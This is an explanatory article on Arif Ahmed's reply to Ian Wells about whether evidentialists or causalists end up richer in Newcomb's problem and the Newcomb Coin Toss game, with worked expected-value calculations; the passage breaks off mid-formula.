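# Arif Ahmed's "Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere" (Mind, 2020)

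## Newcomb's problem and the question "Why ain'cha rich?"

*Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* is an article by Arif Ahmed in decision theory, the branch of philosophy concerned with what makes a choice rational. The journal *Mind* published it online on 24 December 2019 and later in print (volume 129, issue 515, pages 867–886). It is a reply to Ian Wells's *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), which appeared in the journal's previous volume.

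Ahmed and Wells disagree about two rival theories of rational choice. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), a rational agent picks the option that is the best evidence of a good outcome. According to causal decision theory (CDT), she picks the option that she can expect to cause the best outcome. Wells had argued that followers of EDT (evidentialists) end up poorer than followers of CDT (causalists) in a game called the Newcomb Coin Toss, although both have the same opportunities. Ahmed concludes that Wells has not described a game where this is true, and that in another case causalists end up worse off than evidentialists who have the same opportunities. Ahmed is a Cambridge philosopher who defends EDT, most fully in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014).

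In Newcomb's problem, the best-known case on which the two theories disagree, evidentialists foreseeably win far more money than causalists, and many evidentialists have long taken this as a sign that their theory is right. Wells wanted to show that the same kind of argument, applied to a fairer game, counts against evidentialists.

### The problem

Robert Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem to philosophers in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and she keeps the contents of what she takes. Yesterday a highly reliable predictor predicted her choice. The opaque box holds the million if the predictor expected her to one-box, and nothing if the predictor expected her to two-box. She knows all of this except what the prediction was.

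| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Wells and Ahmed both assume that the agent values money in proportion to its amount, so dollars can measure how good an outcome is.

The agent chooses only after the predictor has made the prediction and either put a million dollars in the opaque box or left it empty. Her choice can't change what is in the box, but it is very good evidence of what is there, because the predictor is seldom wrong. Paul Weirich (2015), in a review of *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, describes this as a contrast between good news and good effects. One-boxing is good news about the opaque box but has no effect on its contents, while two-boxing is bad news but makes the agent $1,000 richer than she would otherwise have been.

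### Two ways of weighing the options

Each theory has a formula for the value of an option. Both formulas multiply the value of each possible outcome by a probability and add up the results. They differ only in which probability they use.

Let A be an option and K a circumstance. A circumstance, in Wells's usage, takes in everything that bears on the outcome and lies outside the agent's causal control at the time of choice; David Lewis, one of the founders of CDT, called it a dependency hypothesis. Newcomb's problem has two circumstances that matter: the opaque box is full, or it is empty. Let u(A, K) be the value of the outcome when the agent takes option A in circumstance K. Then the evidential value V and the causal value U of an option are:

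V(A) = Σ P(K | A) × u(A, K)

U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

The sum runs over all the circumstances. P(K) is the probability the agent gives to K as things stand. P(K | A) is the probability of K given that she chooses A, so it treats her choice as evidence. An evidentialist would not normally use circumstances in the definition, since the notion is causal and EDT does not need information about causes. But as Wells notes, Lewis observed that the usual evidentialist definition is equivalent, and Briggs later proved it.

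Suppose the agent believes that the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever way she chooses. If she one-boxes, the probability that the box is full is 0.9. If she two-boxes, it is 0.1. The evidential values are then:

V(one-boxing) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

V(two-boxing) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

These figures are also the expected returns of the two options, meaning their average payoffs when each state is weighted by its probability given that the agent chooses that option. One-boxing has a much higher expected return, so under EDT the agent should one-box. With these prizes, that verdict holds whenever the predictor's reliability exceeds 50.05%, which is far below 90%.

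For CDT the agent needs a single probability that the box is full, the same for both options, because her choice makes no difference to its contents. Call it p. Then:

U(one-boxing) = p × $1,000,000

U(two-boxing) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing yields exactly $1,000 more whatever the value of p, so an agent should take both boxes whether she is nearly sure that the box is empty or nearly sure that it is full.

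| Probability that the box is full | Causal value of one-boxing | Causal value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| 0.1 | $100,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $901,000 |

In the second row, a causalist who knows that she will two-box, and who believes the predictor is 90% accurate, thinks that the box is full with probability 0.1. She therefore values two-boxing at $101,000, as the evidentialist does. They disagree about the value of one-boxing, the option she is about to turn down. The evidentialist values it at $900,000, because an agent who one-boxes probably gets the million. The causalist values it at $100,000, because the box is probably empty and leaving the other one behind would not change its contents.

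Two-boxing dominates one-boxing, since it pays $1,000 more whatever the predictor did. This doesn't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about when dominance is a reason to reject an option. According to Weirich, Ahmed accepts reasoning from dominance only where the states are evidentially independent of the options, which in Newcomb's problem they are not. Causalists require only causal independence, which does hold there. Some authors have tried to avoid the conflict by arguing that EDT, properly applied, also leads to two-boxing. Wells sets their attempts aside, and Ahmed takes it that EDT makes one-boxing the only rational choice.

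Ahmed also argues from other cases in which he thinks the evidentialist choice is plainly right. In one, Betting on the Past, Alice must take one of two bets on a proposition P. The first wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false. The second wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. P is the proposition that the world was, at some earlier time, in a state that would lead Alice to choose the second bet today. Alice is confident that her choices are free and also that earlier events determine them. If she takes the second bet, she can expect to find that P is true and to win $1; if she takes the first, she can expect to find that P is false and to lose $1. Ahmed thinks it obvious that she should take the second. A causalist prefers the first, because it leaves her $9 better off whether P is true or false, and she cannot now change the past. As Weirich points out, this is very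 like Newcomb's problem with a predictor who never errs. A causalist who rejects the evidentialist choice there can reject it here too, and Ahmed's appeal to obviousness will not persuade anyone who doesn't already find that choice obvious.

### The argument from riches

The argument from winnings starts from the fact, accepted by both sides, that one-boxers win more on average than two-boxers. Wells imagines two players, Eva the evidentialist and Casey the causalist, who face Newcomb's problem once a month for many months. Each time, they believe the decision is a one-off and forget the earlier rounds, so neither can learn from experience. Suppose the predictor is right in exactly 90 rounds out of 100. Eva always one-boxes and gets $1,000,000 in 90 rounds and nothing in the other ten, for a total of $90,000,000, or $900,000 a round. Casey always two-boxes and gets $1,001,000 in the ten rounds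 where the predictor is wrong and $1,000 in the other 90, for a total of $10,100,000, or $101,000 a round. These results follow from the description of the game, so nobody needs to run the trial to know them.

Hence the taunt "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", from which Lewis, himself a two-boxer, took the title of *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). Ahmed, in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* (2019), calls it probably the most popular argument for one-boxing. He had already set it out with Huw Price in *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'* (2012), a reply to the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, who had offered a case meant to turn the argument against EDT. Brian Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, reproduces their steps, which run as follows:

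1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. Therefore one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. Therefore anyone who follows CDT in Newcomb's problem must take the option that foreseeably does worse.

Ahmed and Price conclude from this that one-boxing is rational. They argue that if everyone knows in advance that the strategy CDT rules out will do better on average, it is rational to play that strategy.

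The second step excludes cases of luck from the argument. A gambler who stakes her savings on one spin of a roulette wheel and wins is richer than her cautious neighbour, but nobody thinks her wiser for it, because nobody could have foreseen the win. Casey, by contrast, can work out before she starts that she will end up poor, and so can everyone watching.

Ahmed accepts that a two-boxer gets $1,000 more than she would have got by one-boxing. Wolfgang Schwarz's blog post *Why ain'cha rich?* discusses the chapter of Ahmed's book on this point. In that chapter, Ahmed grants that two-boxing is the better option in the agent's situation, but thinks that this "looks beside the point". He thinks causalists simply have an intuition that what would have happened otherwise matters to rational choice, and hold on to it despite "overwhelming empirical evidence" that people who attend to such things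 do worse. Schwarz has the opposite intuition, that practical rationality is a matter of doing the best one can in one's actual situation.

The argument is easy to state in a form that proves nothing. Wells gives this version:

- (A1) In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is the only option that maximises expected return.
- (A2) A choice is rational if and only if it maximises expected return.
- (A3) Therefore one-boxing is the only rational option in Newcomb's problem.

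The first premise is arithmetic ($900,000 against $101,000), but (A2) is a problem. An option's expected return weights each payoff by the probability of the state given that the agent chooses the option. If money stands in for value, this is the formula for V. So (A2) amounts to the claim that a rational agent maximises evidential value, which is EDT itself, and a causalist who rejects EDT has no reason to grant it. Schwarz makes a similar complaint about the word "foreseeably". If an option foreseeably does better just when it has a higher expected payoff, calculated with the agent's conditional probabilities at the time of decision, then the argument for EDT "has EDT as a premise".

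Wells therefore recasts it as an inference to the best explanation, the kind of reasoning by which a doctor goes from a set of symptoms to the disease that would best account for them. Here the symptom is the gap between Eva's bank balance and Casey's:

- (B1) In Newcomb's problem, agents who follow EDT are on average richer than agents who follow CDT.
- (B2) The best explanation of this is that EDT gives rational advice and CDT gives irrational advice.
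- (B3) Therefore, in Newcomb's problem, EDT gives rational advice and CDT does not.

This is a much better argument. Causalists accept (B1). (B2) rests on the ordinary thought that people who choose well tend to do well, and that when one group keeps doing better than another, the way they choose may be the reason. It does not define rationality as maximising anything. If (B2) is true, it is a serious problem for CDT.

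But the strength of this kind of inference depends on how much better its explanation is than the alternatives, and one group might be richer than another for other reasons. Causalists can agree that it pays to be a one-boxer. According to Weirich, they generally concede that someone who expects to face Newcomb's problem would be rational to turn herself into a one-boxer before the predictor starts work, if she could. But they deny that one-boxing is rational once the boxes are on the table. By then almost every one-boxer is choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and almost every two-boxer is choosing between nothing and $1,000. On this reply, which Ahmed calls the opportunity defence, two-boxers are poorer because less money was available to them, not because they chose badly. Eva and Casey played by the same rules and against the same predictor, but it is a further question whether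 they were offered the same thing.

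## Wells's case that evidentialists lose a fair game

### The opportunity defence

Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave the causalist answer to the argument from riches in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). They argued that if someone is very good at predicting behaviour and gives large sums to people he expects to be irrational, irrational people will get rich. Lewis agreed, writing that two-boxers "never were given any choice about whether to have a million". He preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since nobody's choice causes the reward. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024), Isaacs and Levinstein make the causalist's point by saying that evidentialists are richer because they tend to walk into better rooms, not because they choose better once inside.

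Evidentialists sometimes need a similar defence. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a dialogue between a one-boxer and a two-boxer, uses an example from Gibbard and Harper in which both boxes are transparent. An evidentialist who sees that the first box is empty takes both and leaves with $1,000. Fred sees a million in his first box, takes only that box, and leaves far richer. Both sides agree that Fred was foolish to leave $1,000 behind, so both must attribute his wealth to what his boxes contained. Gallow's one-boxer replies that Fred had different evidence and so faced a different choice, while two people in Newcomb's problem have the same evidence and face the same choice.

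A two-boxer can admit to envying a one-boxer and still defend two-boxing. The blog post *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* quotes a passage from James Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) about Rachel, who takes the $1,000, and Irene, who refuses it and is rich. Rachel wishes she were more like Irene, but in Joyce's words she is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice". The post rejects this defence, arguing that Rachel has nothing to envy except Irene's choice. A being who paid people for having a certain gene would put everyone else at an unfair disadvantage, but Newcomb's predictor pays anyone it expects to one-box, whatever their reasoning.

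Wells uses an example, Bluecomb, to explain why causalists are unmoved by this. The boxes and sums are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but the day before the choice a reliable observer looked at the agent's eyes and put the million in the opaque box only if he judged them to be blue. Every month blue-eyed Blue takes one box and nearly always gets $1,000,000, while green-eyed Green takes both and nearly always gets $1,000. Yet Blue could have had $1,000 more each time by taking both boxes, and Green could not have done any better.

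CDT and EDT both favour two-boxing in Bluecomb, because an agent who knows her own eye colour learns nothing about the box from her choice. Wells therefore invents an "insane theory" that recommends one-boxing there, and supposes that its followers tend to have blue eyes. These followers are richer than people who choose sensibly, but the best explanation is their eye colour.

Wells then supposes that the predictor in Newcomb's problem uses a brain scan to detect a neural property E, which one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. Eva is rich because people with E usually get a chance at the million, and Casey is poor because people without E usually don't. If so, good advice is not the best explanation of the gap between them, and (B2) is false. An evidentialist can object that E, unlike eye colour, is connected with how the agent will choose, but by the time she chooses, she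 cannot change the result of yesterday's scan any more than she can change her eye colour.

### A game in which the better chooser wins

Winnings still matter under the opportunity defence. In Coin Toss, another of Wells's examples, a distributor tosses a fair coin and puts a $6,000 check in a box if it lands heads, or a $4,000 invoice if it lands tails. The agent can buy the box for $3,000 or take it for free. Watson always takes it for free, so he gains $6,000 or loses $4,000, an average gain of $1,000 a round. Dudley always buys it, so he gains $3,000 or loses $7,000, an average loss of $2,000 a round.

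Dudley gets the check as often as Watson does, so he can't complain about his opportunities. He is poorer because he keeps paying for something he could have for nothing. How well an agent does depends on her circumstances as well as her choice, and she shouldn't be praised or blamed for her circumstances. Wells therefore thinks that comparing people's winnings is a guide to their rationality only if their circumstances don't differ systematically. Coin Toss meets that condition, but Bluecomb and Newcomb's problem do not.

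To turn the argument from riches against EDT, a causalist needs a game that is as fair as Coin Toss but in which the two theories lead to different choices. Frank Arntzenius proposed a bet on baseball, but Wells agrees with Ahmed and Price that Arntzenius's argument fails. Wells introduces his own case with a simpler game, Viewcomb, which is Newcomb's problem except that the agent may either look inside the opaque box for free before choosing or pay a fee to choose without looking.

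Casey looks, and takes both boxes whatever she sees. Eva would do the same if she looked, because once she knows what is in the opaque box, leaving the other one costs her $1,000. But she can foresee this, and two-boxing is a sign that the opaque box is empty. If she pays the fee not to look, she will one-box, which is a sign that the opaque box is full. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, she would pay up to $799,000, the difference between the expected returns of one-boxing and two-boxing.

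Viewcomb does not help a causalist who wants to argue from winnings, though it may seem strange to pay so much to stay ignorant. Evidentialists still end up richer than causalists after paying the fee, and the predictor still decides who gets a chance at the million.

### Newcomb Coin Toss

Newcomb Coin Toss keeps the option of paying not to look, but a coin decides who gets the money. It runs as follows:

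1. The distributor tosses a fair coin and puts the $6,000 check in the box on heads, or the $4,000 invoice on tails.
2. The predictor predicts whether the agent will buy the box for $3,000 or take it for free.
3. The predictor switches a light on or off, following the rule in the table below.
4. The agent either looks at the light, which costs nothing, or pays $2,000 to go ahead without looking.
5. The agent buys the box or takes it for free.

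| Contents of the box | Predictor expects her to buy | Predictor expects her to take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Check | A second fair coin decides: on or off | On |
| Invoice | Off | A second fair coin decides: on or off |

The coin has already settled what is in the box, so the prediction affects only the light. But the light carries some information about the contents, and how Eva interprets it depends on what she is about to do.

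Suppose that the predictor never errs and that Eva sees the light on. If she buys the box, the predictor expected her to, and in that case the light can be on only if the box holds the check. Buying then brings her a certain $3,000, the check less the price. If she takes the box for free, the predictor expected that instead. The light would then be on every time the box held the check, and half the time it held the invoice, so the check is twice as likely as the invoice. Her evidential values are:

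V(buying, light on) = $6,000 − $3,000 = $3,000

V(taking free, light on) = 2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000 ≈ $2,667

Now suppose that she sees the light off. If she buys, the invoice is twice as likely as the check. If she takes the box for free, it must hold the invoice, because with the check in it the light would be on. So:

V(buying, light off) = 1/3 × $3,000 − 2/3 × $7,000 ≈ −$3,667

V(taking free, light off) = −$4,000

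Either way, buying has the higher evidential value, by about $333. But before she sees the light, Eva gives the check a probability of one half whichever option she considers, since the coin is fair and the predictor has no influence on it:

V(buying) = 1/2 × $3,000 − 1/2 × $7,000 = −$2,000

V(taking free) = 1/2 × $6,000 − 1/2 × $4,000 = $1,000

It looks odd that buying should be better if the light is on, better if it is off, and yet $3,000 worse before she looks. The reason is that people who take the box for free see the light on three times out of four, while people who buy it see the light on only once in four. Weighted by those frequencies, the values agree with the ones above:

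Buying: 1/4 × $3,000 + 3/4 × (−$3,667) ≈ −$2,000

Taking free: 3/4 × $2,667 + 1/4 × (−$4,000) ≈ $1,000

Taking the box for free is therefore good news about the light. Once Eva has seen the light, that news has no further value to her, and buying ranks higher.

The predictor need not be perfect, but it must be very good. If it is right 99% of the time, Wells calculates that buying is worth about $2,900 and taking the box for free about $2,700 when the light is on, and about −$3,700 and −$3,900 when it is off. With these prizes, buying is the better option after seeing the light only if the predictor is right at least about 97% of the time, whereas a predictor barely better than chance is enough in Newcomb's problem.

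### Why Eva pays and Casey does not

Eva is a reflective agent, so she knows in advance that she will buy the box if she looks at the light. Before looking, she values that at −$2,000. If she pays the fee, she learns nothing new and will take the box for free. She values that at $1,000, or −$1,000 after the $2,000 fee. Paying has the smaller expected loss, so she pays, and she would pay any fee below $3,000. Isaacs and Levinstein say that the fee in a game like Viewcomb stops the agent from later choosing something she now foresees as worse, and Eva's $2,000 does the same.

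Casey has no such worry. Let x be the probability she gives to the check after seeing the light. As in Newcomb's problem, she uses the same probability for both options:

U(buying) = x × $3,000 − (1 − x) × $7,000 = $10,000x − $7,000

U(taking free) = x × $6,000 − (1 − x) × $4,000 = $10,000x − $4,000

Taking the box for free is $3,000 better for every value of x. Casey knows that she will do so whether or not she looks, so she has no reason to pay. Weatherson observes that a causalist would also pay the fee if she thought she would become an evidentialist before the second stage.

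| Player | First stage | Second stage | Heads | Tails | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | Pays $2,000 not to look | Takes the box for free | +$4,000 | −$6,000 | −$1,000 |
| Casey | Looks at the light | Takes the box for free | +$6,000 | −$4,000 | +$1,000 |

Wells builds a new argument on this result, with the same structure as the one-boxers' argument about Newcomb's problem:

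- (E1) In Newcomb Coin Toss, reflective agents who follow CDT are on average richer than reflective agents who follow EDT.
- (E2) The best explanation of this is that CDT gives rational advice and EDT gives irrational advice.
- (E3) Therefore, in Newcomb Coin Toss, CDT gives rational advice and EDT does not.

The first premise follows from the calculations. Wells defends the second by pointing out that the distributor tosses the coin before the predictor does anything, and that it lands heads as often for Eva as for Casey. So Eva can't say that Casey had more money in front of her. Both take the box for free in the end, and the only difference between them is the $2,000 that Eva chose to pay. Wells matches the evidentialists' own taunt with "when it's fair, why ya poor?" According to Wells, Casey envies Eva's opportunities but not her decisions in Newcomb's problem, whereas here Eva envies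 Casey for her decisions.

Lewis had looked for a case in which one-boxers would be the ones who end up poorer, and concluded that none could exist. He imagined a predictor who announces that he will leave a million for anyone he expects to make the choice that is irrational under EDT. If the agent believes him, that choice becomes excellent evidence that she will get the million, so EDT now counts it as rational, which contradicts the description of the game. Lewis called the dispute a standoff. Newcomb Coin Toss avoids the contradiction because nobody in it rewards any choice in advance. Eva loses money because she foresees a purchase she doesn't want to make and pays to prevent it.

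### Could Eva bind herself?

If Eva could fix both choices at the start, she would save the fee and take the box for free. That plan has an evidential value of $1,000 for her, more than any other. She would then do exactly as well as Casey, and (E1) would be false. An evidentialist can therefore object that the problem is Eva's inability to bind herself.

Wells replies that there are two versions of the game. In the binding version, the agent writes both decisions on a card, and a proxy carries them out while she watches from a soundproof glass cell. In the other version there is no proxy, and she has strong evidence that at the second stage she will do whatever she then thinks rational. Following the philosopher John Pollock, Wells counts something as an option only if the agent is certain that she will do it if she tries. Without a proxy, Eva is not certain that she will save the fee and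 then take the box for free if she tries, so this plan is not one of her options. Wells accepts that his argument fails for the binding version, but he needs only one game in which it succeeds.

An evidentialist might answer that losing money because one cannot bind oneself does not discredit a theory. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended standard decision theory in this way in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2004). They describe agents who make a disastrous series of choices because they cannot bind themselves, and they adopt the principle that bad results that arise only for such agents do not count against a theory. Meacham argues in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) that this principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and should be rejected.

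Wells draws on Meacham's discussion and gives two reasons of his own for resisting the evidentialist's answer. One is that Eva's inability to bind herself does not explain why she does worse than Casey, since Casey can't bind herself either. This seems right as far as it goes. The inability does hurt Eva and not Casey, but only because following EDT would lead Eva to want to buy the box after seeing the light.

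Wells's other reason is that a game with binding and a game without it offer different options, so they are different decision problems. Good results in one don't excuse bad results in the other. He does accept the weaker principle that if no theory can avoid a bad result without binding, that result doesn't count against any theory in particular. This doesn't help the evidentialist, because a causalist avoids Eva's loss without binding herself.

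Wells has a further worry about the binding version. If an evidentialist could bind herself to follow CDT throughout the game, her own theory would require her to do so. Binding oneself to a different theory can make sense if one expects to become irrational, lose information or change one's values, but Eva expects none of these. However, causalists are open to a similar charge, because they generally concede that it would be rational to turn oneself into a one-boxer ahead of Newcomb's problem.

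## Ahmed's reply: the two agents do not have the same opportunities

Ahmed defends EDT against this argument with three claims:

1. Wells has not presented a decision problem in which evidentialists have the same opportunities as causalists and still end up poorer.
2. Newcomb Coin Toss can be turned into four possible decision problems. Evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in every one of them, though they typically have better opportunities too.
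3. In another case, causalists have the same opportunities as evidentialists and end up worse off.

These claims appear in the article's abstract, which does not identify the four problems or describe the other case. Weatherson reports Ahmed's main objection to Wells, as do Isaacs and Levinstein. The objection concerns what Eva and Casey believe when they decide whether to pay the fee. It resembles an answer that Ahmed and Price gave some years earlier to Frank Arntzenius, whose example involved betting on baseball.

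### The Yankees and the Red Sox

Arntzenius published the example in *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory* (2008). The Yankees and the Red Sox play a long series of games, and the Yankees win 90% of them. Before each game the agent must place one of two bets. Just before she bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win her bet, but not which team will win.

| Bet | Yankees win (90%) | Red Sox win (10%) | Average per game |
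|---|---|---|---|
| On the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 | +$0.70 |
| On the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 | −$0.70 |

Suppose the predictor tells an evidentialist that she will win her bet. A winning bet on the Red Sox pays $2 and a winning bet on the Yankees pays $1, so she bets on the Red Sox. If the predictor tells her that she will lose, she still prefers the Red Sox, because a losing bet on them costs $1 and a losing bet on the Yankees costs $2. So she always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents a game. A causalist reasons that the predictor's announcement, taken on its own, is no evidence about which team will win. She still thinks the Yankees are 90% likely to win, so she bets on them and gains an average of 70 cents a game.

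This looks like the case that Lewis could not find, in which evidentialists are the ones who end up poor. Ahmed and Price replied that Arntzenius had averaged over the wrong set of choices. Wells accepts their answer and explains that an evidentialist never chooses the bet that she expects, at the time, to do worse. Before the predictor speaks, she expects bets on the Red Sox to do worse, but she would not choose them then. Afterwards she does bet on the Red Sox, but by then she expects that bet to do better than the alternative.

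A run of 100 games, 90 of which the Yankees win, shows where the 70 cents come from:

| | Games where the predictor announces a win | Games where the predictor announces a loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bets on the Yankees | 90 games at +$1 | 10 games at −$2 | +$70 |
| Always bets on the Red Sox | 10 games at +$2 | 90 games at −$1 | −$70 |

Among agents who hear the same announcement, those who bet on the Red Sox finish $1 ahead of those who bet on the Yankees. Red Sox bettors do worse overall because they hear bad news nine times as often as good news.

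Ahmed and Price also argued that the example is subtly incoherent, drawing on Michael Dummett's discussion of when it is coherent to believe that a cause can come after its effect. Isaacs and Levinstein, who reject EDT, are not convinced by the example either, and find it odd that the predictor can foresee whether a bet will win. Schwarz is less forgiving of evidentialists. He grants that they don't foreseeably do worse if "foreseeably" means "on the evidence the agent has when she chooses", but points out that anyone watching the series can see that the causalists are getting richer.

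### How Wells avoided the earlier answer

To get around Ahmed and Price's answer, a causalist needs a single moment at which the evidentialist both makes her choice and expects to do worse than the causalist. Wells first tries to create one in the baseball example by letting the agent pay a small fee, before the series begins, to silence the predictor for all the games.

Eva pays for the predictor's silence because she will bet on the Red Sox every time if he speaks, and lose 70 cents a game. Without his predictions, she will bet on the Yankees and gain 70 cents a game. If Casey could count on herself to bet on the Yankees whatever the predictor told her, she would keep the fee and finish ahead of Eva. Both of them could see this before the first game, so the comparison doesn't mix two points of view.

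But Casey can't count on herself to do that. Suppose the predictor has told her that she will lose, and let q be the probability she now gives to a Yankees win. Then:

U(betting on the Yankees) = q × $1 − (1 − q) × $2 = $3q − $2

U(betting on the Red Sox) = −q × $1 + (1 − q) × $2 = $2 − $3q

The Yankees are the better bet only if q is greater than 2/3. But if Casey is certain to lose, the Yankees will win exactly when she bets on the Red Sox, so q is also the probability that she will bet on the Red Sox. If she is reflective and is going to bet on the Yankees, she knows it, so q is low and the Red Sox are the better bet. If she then starts to expect that she will bet on the Red Sox, q rises and the Yankees look better again. Wells compares this to Death in Damascus, a problem from Gibbard and Harper in which a man trying to avoid Death has reason to change his destination whenever he settles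 on one. Since Casey can't foresee that she will always bet on the Yankees, she pays the fee too, and does no better than Eva.

Newcomb Coin Toss still has the fee but not the instability. Casey prefers to take the box for free whatever she believes about its contents or her own choice, so she can predict what she will do. Eva expects an average loss of $1,000 when she pays, and can see that Casey expects an average gain of $1,000 at the same stage. The comparison no longer conflates what one agent expects at two different times, but it still compares two agents who expect different things, and Ahmed objects to this.

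### What each agent can expect at the first stage

As Weatherson reports the objection, Eva knows at the first stage that she will follow EDT later, and Casey knows that she will follow CDT. They therefore have different evidence about what will happen after they look at the light, which bears on whether to look. Isaacs and Levinstein, citing Ahmed, accept the point and conclude that the two agents face different decision problems. This is a notable concession, since they, like Wells, have their own argument against EDT.

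The objection relies on a strict test, by which two people face the same choice only if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. The one-boxer in Gallow's dialogue gives this test, and Gallow notes that the one-boxer's views agree with those in Ahmed's 2014 book. In Newcomb Coin Toss, Eva and Casey both want money and can both either pay or look, but they assign different probabilities to what will happen if they look.

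The menu below lists the options from which each agent chooses. Its values come from Wells's appendix, but the menu is a reconstruction of Ahmed's objection and may differ from his presentation.

| | Average result if she pays the fee | Average result if she looks at the light |
|---|---|---|
| Eva | −$1,000 | −$2,000 |
| Casey | −$1,000 | +$1,000 |

Eva and Casey each pick the better item on their own menu. Eva ends up $2,000 worse off because Casey's menu has an item worth $1,000 and Eva's does not. In a discussion of Ahmed's book, Schwarz imagines a similar case, in which he gives a dinner where causalists order from a five-star menu while evidentialists must choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causalists eat better, but this is no evidence that their theory is right.

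The two theories agree about the first stage. The coin is fair, and neither paying nor looking is evidence about how it landed, so each option's evidential and causal values are equal given any belief about what the agent will do later. If Eva became convinced that she would take the box for free after looking, she would look. If Casey became convinced that she would buy it, she would pay, as Weatherson also observes. So one pays and the other looks because they have different beliefs about what they will do later.

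Wells's own remarks about binding give the objection some support. By his test, saving the fee and then taking the box for free is an option for Casey, because she is certain that she would carry out the plan, but not for Eva, who is not certain that she would. Wells also holds that decision problems with different options are different problems. If he is right, it is hard to see how Eva and Casey can face the same problem when they decide whether to pay.

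Wells could reply that Eva has fewer options only because of what she would do. A gambler who pays a friend to look after her wallet may be acting sensibly, given what she would do with the money, but this doesn't make her gambling sensible. Similarly, Eva may be right to pay the fee and still be open to criticism for the purchase she is paying to prevent. I think this is the best reading of Wells's complaint, but it moves the dispute to the second stage. If buying the box after seeing the light would be a mistake, that is a problem for EDT whether or not anyone pays a fee. Otherwise, Eva is merely paying to avoid a choice that looks bad to her now but will look good to her later.

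### Buyers and takers who see the same light

Suppose that 800 people look at the light, 400 then buy the box and 400 take it for free, and the predictor never errs. The table below, again reconstructed from the rules of Wells's game, shows the results if the coins land exactly as often as expected.

| | Light on | Light off | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers | 100 people, 100 with the check: average +$3,000 | 300 people, 100 with the check: average −$3,667 | 400 people, 200 with the check: average −$2,000 |
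| Takers | 300 people, 200 with the check: average +$2,667 | 100 people, none with the check: average −$4,000 | 400 people, 200 with the check: average +$1,000 |

Buyers do better than takers under each light but worse overall, because they see the light off more often. The same reversal appeared in Eva's evidential values, and statisticians call it Simpson's paradox. With Wells's 99% reliable predictor, buyers still do better under each light, but 74.5% of them see the light off, compared with 25.5% of takers.

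The baseball bets had the same pattern, with the predictor's announcement in place of the light, and an evidentialist can give the same answer. People who buy the box lose $2,000 on average, if the average is taken before anyone has seen the light. But an evidentialist buys the box only after she has seen the light, and people who have seen what she has seen do better on average if they buy.

A causalist will not be persuaded by this, because buyers also have the check more often under each light. Among people whose boxes have the same contents, takers are always $3,000 ahead. So the opportunity defence applies here just as it does in Newcomb's problem. Buyers do better under each light because they had more money in front of them. Wells suggests in a footnote about Viewcomb that average winnings show nothing about rationality so long as some decision is at a disadvantage. Here, the decision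 to take the box for free is at a disadvantage under each light.

These comparisons suggest why Ahmed might say that evidentialists do at least as well in every problem drawn from the example. The next table divides the game by what the agent knows or expects when she chooses. It is also a reconstruction, and its five rows may not match Ahmed's four problems.

| Situation | Evidentialist's choice and average | Causalist's choice and average |
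|---|---|---|
| First stage, expecting to follow EDT later | Pays: −$1,000 | Pays: −$1,000 |
| First stage, expecting to follow CDT later | Looks: +$1,000 | Looks: +$1,000 |
| Second stage, after paying the fee | Takes the box for free: −$1,000 | Takes the box for free: −$1,000 |
| Second stage, light on | Buys: +$3,000 | Takes the box for free: +$2,667 |
| Second stage, light off | Buys: −$3,667 | Takes the box for free: −$4,000 |

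The evidentialist does no worse than the causalist in any row. Wells gets his result by comparing the evidentialist in the first row with the causalist in the second. He would call this the natural comparison, since a reflective agent expects to keep following her current theory. Weatherson also doubts that Ahmed's complaint is fair, because evidentialists and causalists have different beliefs in Newcomb's problem too.

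The table gives evidentialists no argument against CDT. In three rows the two agents do equally well, and in the other two the evidentialist has the check more often. Ahmed similarly grants in his second claim that evidentialists typically have the better opportunities in his four problems.

### The case against causalists

Ahmed's third claim is more ambitious. If causalists do worse than evidentialists who have the same opportunities, they can't reply that less money was available to them. Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden's *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions* (2016) had already argued from winnings against CDT, using a non-standard version of Newcomb's problem, but Wells thinks the opportunity defence answers that argument too.

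By Wells's standard of equal opportunity, such a case is not easy to construct. Suppose that causalists and evidentialists make a single choice, that each circumstance K comes up equally often for both groups, and that it comes up as often as the causalist expects. The average winnings of people who choose option A are then:

Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

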